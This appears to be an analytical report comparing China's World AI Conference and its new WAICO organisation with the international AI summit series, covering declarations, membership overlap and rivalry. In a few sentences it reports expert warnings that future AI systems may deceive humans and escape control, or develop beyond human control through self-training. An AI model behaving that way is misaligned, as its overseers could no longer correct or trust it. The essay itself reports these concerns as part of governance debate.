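The official documents are a poor guide to what people discuss at WAIC. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on AI safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025, out of more than 100 smaller forums that year. It held its own forum on frontier safety in 2024, the day after the release of the Shanghai declaration, which barely addressed the subject.

The number of forums hardly changed in 2025, but safety became more prominent. The CnAISDA session that July was the conference's first main session explicitly about safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned there that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At another main session, Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, said that systems that run their own training could develop beyond human control. The action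 plan included neither warning.

The bluntest text from Shanghai that week was the unofficial "Shanghai Consensus". Chinese and foreign scientists produced it at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held on 22–25 July, just before WAIC opened. The computer scientists Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell started this series of meetings in October 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The signatories, who included Yao, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Fu Ying, warned that future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". They wanted developers to give assurances that their systems were safe, and governments to agree on red lines, with compliance that others could verify. The signatories spoke for themselves, so the document is evidence of what leading Chinese experts think,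 not of Chinese policy.

These experts were also connected to the summits. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese work on AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, and lists the attendance of senior Chinese figures at Bletchley among the steps that led to CnAISDA. In 2026 CnAISDA held a closed evening meeting at WAIC for more than 70 people, including delegates from Britain, the United States and India. Yao named misuse, loss of control over long periods and "cognitive erosion" as the three main risks, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance.

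Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up* reports that autonomous agents received more attention at the 2026 conference, and that Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, noticed more talk in China about cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Points 8 and 9 of the chair's statement now cover these subjects. The statement still doesn't mention biological weapons or deceptive models, which experts had raised in Shanghai a year earlier.

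New Delhi's programme was also broader than its declaration. Bengio, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and Adam Beaumont, the director of Britain's AI Security Institute, took part in a session there on the scientific evidence about AI risks, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). It would be unfair to conclude from comparing Shanghai's forums with New Delhi's declaration that only Shanghai had discussed safety.

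### Have the two series moved towards each other?

The New Delhi declaration and the 2026 chair's statement are so similar on development that several paragraphs could appear in either. Both recommend open-source AI, energy-saving systems, retraining for workers and wider access for poorer countries.

The summit series and China have moved in opposite directions on frontier safety. The New Delhi signatories did not mention frontier models in February 2026, but five months later China, as host in Shanghai, asked the companies that build them to be prudent. China added this request without cutting back on development, which still dominates its statement. Neither text goes nearly as far on frontier safety as what ministers accepted in Seoul.

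The comparison also somewhat favors Shanghai, because China could write what it liked in a chair's statement, whereas India needed wording that 87 countries, including the United States, would endorse. A chair's statement from India alone might have contained more on safety.

Lu's explanation, that Chinese models have become good enough to worry Beijing, fits the change in Shanghai but not the summits, where the language on safety weakened as models became more capable. Changes in host and in American policy probably mattered more there. If so, the summits' move away from safety would be easier to reverse than a change in Beijing's view of its own technology.

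## Is Shanghai a rival to the summits or a complement?

Shanghai and the summits would be rivals if governments had to choose between them, if each tried to take subjects away from the other, or if they wrote incompatible rules. They would be complements if they served different countries or did different work, and accepted each other's role. Some evidence fits both descriptions. Separate memberships, for example, could mean that the forums are dividing up the work or that they are forming blocs. A better test is whether a country loses anything by taking part in both.

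The answer may also differ between the Shanghai meeting and WAICO. The meeting is a yearly event without members, while WAICO will have members, votes and a secretariat, so it could compete in ways that a conference can't. Most of the analysts who see a rivalry are writing about WAICO.

### Recognition by the summits and the UN

The Paris signatories treated Shanghai's conference as part of the same process as their own summit. In the sixth paragraph of their statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they named the 2025 World AI Conference among the "next AI milestones" for following up their commitments. France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Canada all signed the statement, and they would probably not have signed if they had thought the conference hostile.

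The endorsement is mild, however. The same sentence also lists a summit in Kigali, a forum on AI ethics in Thailand and the AI for Good summit. China signed and had an obvious interest in seeing its conference included, while the United States and Britain did not sign. The signatories also named WAIC as a whole, not its governmental meeting, five months before China proposed WAICO.

China, for its part, was still endorsing summit texts in February 2026, when it was already planning its own organisation.

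The Paris and Shanghai texts also both support the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence, and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss what to do. The Paris signatories reaffirmed their commitment to both and wanted to align the various efforts and avoid duplication. Neither set of texts therefore presents its own series as the main forum.

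UN Secretary-General Guterres attended both the conference and the WAICO signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. He added that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI. His visit showed goodwill, but his remark about WAICO only describes its origin and gives it no UN mandate. A secretary-general has good reason to welcome a body that promises to support the UN, if only to keep it close to the UN.

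China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarising a report by the Chinese business outlet Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape governance "outside the United Nations system". That is accurate, but the summits are also outside the UN system.

### WAICO from proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at WAIC on 26 July 2025. He warned the delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Xi promoted the idea at a summit of Pacific Rim leaders in South Korea that November, and China was stepping up preparations by June 2026, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*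 (2026).

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement for China on 16 July 2026, alongside representatives of 28 other countries. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs names deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among them. CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reported that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. Ministers signed for Brunei and Togo, and diplomats posted to China signed for the other six.

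WAICO did not begin operating when the agreement was signed. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, according to the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reports that three days later a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China was the first member to ratify and 38 countries were now founding members. The spokesperson still described WAICO as under preparation. Xinhua's July headline, which described mankind as creating the organisation, was therefore somewhat premature.

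The agreement commits WAICO to the UN Charter, national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", and any state may join, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese technical standards. It lists three priorities for WAICO:

- building AI capacity in developing countries through training, joint research and technology cooperation
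- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encouraging open-source development
- supporting the UN, including its Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for the scientific panel and the dialogue.

None of these priorities is about testing frontier models, though the agreement's general aims include safe and trustworthy AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions. This function is the most likely to make WAICO compete with other organisations.

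WAICO will have a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) explains that the Council needs two-thirds of all member states present and must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. If all 38 founding members ratify, the Council could meet with 26 of them. With no abstentions, 18 votes would then be enough for a decision, which is fewer than half of the members. China has one vote like every other member, but as host and main sponsor it will probably have far more influence than that.

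It is less clear what a decision would oblige members to do. Xinhua reporters 孙 and 周 (2026) write in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* that joining will not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or place "unnecessary" limits on its AI development. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for some limits, but the statement is mainly meant to reassure members that they can go on working with whomever they like.

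### Which countries are in both camps?

SESEC's list of the 29 original signatories makes it possible to check how many had also endorsed the summit texts.

| Summit text | WAICO's 29 original signatories that endorsed it | Countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 4 | Brazil, China, Indonesia, Kenya |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | 2 | Indonesia, Kenya |
| Paris statement (2025) | 9 | Brazil, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa |
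| New Delhi declaration (2026) | At least 2 | China and Russia, probably among others |

The New Delhi figure is a minimum, and the true overlap is probably much larger because 87 countries endorsed that declaration. None of the eight countries that joined WAICO in late July had signed in Paris, though Iran had endorsed the New Delhi text.

The hosts of Bletchley and Seoul invited fewer than 30 governments, and most of WAICO's 29 founders were not among them, so the low numbers for those summits are weak evidence of what the founders wanted. Paris is a better test because far more countries took part. Twenty of the 29 founders, including Russia, Pakistan, Malaysia and Ethiopia, did not sign there. WAICO has therefore attracted many governments that had not signed at the summits by 2025, which fits the idea that WAICO and the summits serve different countries.

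Indonesia endorsed the Bletchley, Seoul ministerial and Paris texts, and then sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs to sign the WAICO agreement. Kenya also endorsed those texts and signed the agreement, and it belongs to the safety institutes' network. Neither country appears to have had to give anything up to take part in both, which is the best evidence against a simple rivalry over members.

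There is much less overlap in the other direction. SESEC's list of 37 countries includes no G7 or EU member, none of the four governments that have hosted summits, and neither Switzerland nor the United Arab Emirates, which plan to host the next two. South Korea, France and India signed the Paris text that named WAIC as a milestone, but so far they have not joined WAICO. Thailand's leader spoke at the 2026 opening, but the country isn't on the list. Governments are evidently more willing to recognise or attend the conference than to join the organisation.

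### Do the existing forums leave most countries out?

Chinese officials present WAICO as filling a gap by welcoming countries that had no seat elsewhere, not as taking members from anyone. Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin told the 2026 governance meeting that all countries were welcome to join, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026).

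Xiao Qian, a vice dean at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, makes a more careful version of the case in *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026). Xiao argues that poorer countries struggle to take part meaningfully because governance has become fragmented and a few countries hold most of the capacity to shape AI. Xiao adds that, for many of these poorer countries, uses of AI in health or farming are more urgent than debates about governing frontier models. Xiao also counts export controls on advanced chips among the new barriers, a point on which the interests of China and poorer countries coincide.

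The complaint that the summits leave out developing countries was fair in 2024, when the Seoul leaders' session and the safety institutes' network included almost none. It is much weaker now, because India, a Global South country, hosted the New Delhi summit, and more than twice as many countries endorsed that summit's declaration as have signed up to WAICO. But an endorsement is worth less than a vote in a standing organisation, and the summits don't give any country such a vote.

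Not all of WAICO's supporters present it as filling a gap. *Development under control*, an article in the Belarusian state outlet SB News, describes it as a contrast to a West that wants to monopolise AI. Belarus's foreign minister had already called the organisation "extremely necessary" at the UN Security Council in September 2025. China can't fully control how confrontational WAICO looks if some of its founders want confrontation.

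### What WAICO might compete over

In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance. Schaefer sees it as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to move the Global South onto Chinese AI technology. WAICO's plan to match supply with demand fits the second aim well, since China would be by far the largest supplier among the members.

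Schaefer's example of a Western-led body is the Global Partnership on AI, which is linked to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. SESEC makes the same comparison. Neither names the summits as the target. A standing organisation with a work programme competes more naturally with another of the same kind than with a meeting that moves from country to country.

Schaefer also doubts that WAICO will achieve much. China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance organisations have not been very successful, and although this offer is more attractive than most, Schaefer wants to see a broader range of countries sign before believing in it. The eight that joined two weeks after the ceremony do not really meet that condition. Georgia and Brunei add some variety, but none of the eight is a major AI developer. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's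 population and territory, but China itself accounts for much of that.

Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, is more impressed by the appeal of China's offer. Most countries have no frontier AI company, so a promise to protect them from exclusion will probably matter more to them than Washington expects. Costigan sees two limits to this appeal. China's claim to be a developing country becomes less convincing as its economic power grows, and Beijing may put its own politics ahead of its promises of diversity. Costigan's example is Taiwan, which is building a language model on local government data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters. Beijing seems unlikely to support that project in the name of cultural diversity.

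European analysts disagree about whether WAICO is meant to set norms. One contributor to a collection of views from CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, sees direct competition for diplomatic and normative influence and considers Serbia's membership a warning to Europe, but calls China's bid for leadership more aspirational than impactful so far. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the think tank, replies that treating WAICO mainly as a norm-setting body "might be the wrong starting point". Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) is closer to the first view, and argues that China wants to set the rules for AI use now that its models are catching up with American ones.

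The published priorities favour Blablová's reading, since two of the three concern training, technology and trade. But over a longer period the two readings could both be true. A country that trains its engineers in Shanghai and builds its services on Chinese models may end up following Chinese technical standards without voting for them. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to this de facto adoption.

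WAICO has limited consequences for the summits because they produce voluntary texts, which leave few rules for it to contradict. If WAICO starts harmonising standards, it is more likely to conflict with the OECD or international standards bodies. Of the summits, WAICO overlaps most with New Delhi's, because both offer poorer countries wider access to AI, and least with the work begun at Bletchley. If the summits focus more on development in poorer countries, they will compete more directly with China for those countries' attention.

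### American participation in Shanghai

The Shanghai meeting and the summits can also become separate because people stop attending. Thome finds that American representation at WAIC has declined as the conference has become more international. Elon Musk took part at a high level until 2025, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt came that year. Earlier speakers also included former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. None of them came in 2026.

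A decline in American attendance is plausible, but a list of famous speakers is weak evidence for it. Kissinger died in 2023, and Hinton is British-Canadian, so neither absence shows that Americans are staying away. Some less famous Americans did attend in 2026, including Samm Sacks, and American delegates joined the closed safety meeting that CnAISDA held during the conference. Thome's examples show that Shanghai has lost its famous American speakers, but not how many American researchers or company staff still go.

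If American officials stay away from Shanghai, the summits are one of the few multilateral settings where they and their Chinese counterparts can discuss AI, which gives China a reason to keep attending. Xiaomeng Lu noted in July 2026 that a bilateral AI dialogue between the two governments was also taking shape, and suggested that safety could be one of the few subjects where their interests begin to overlap.
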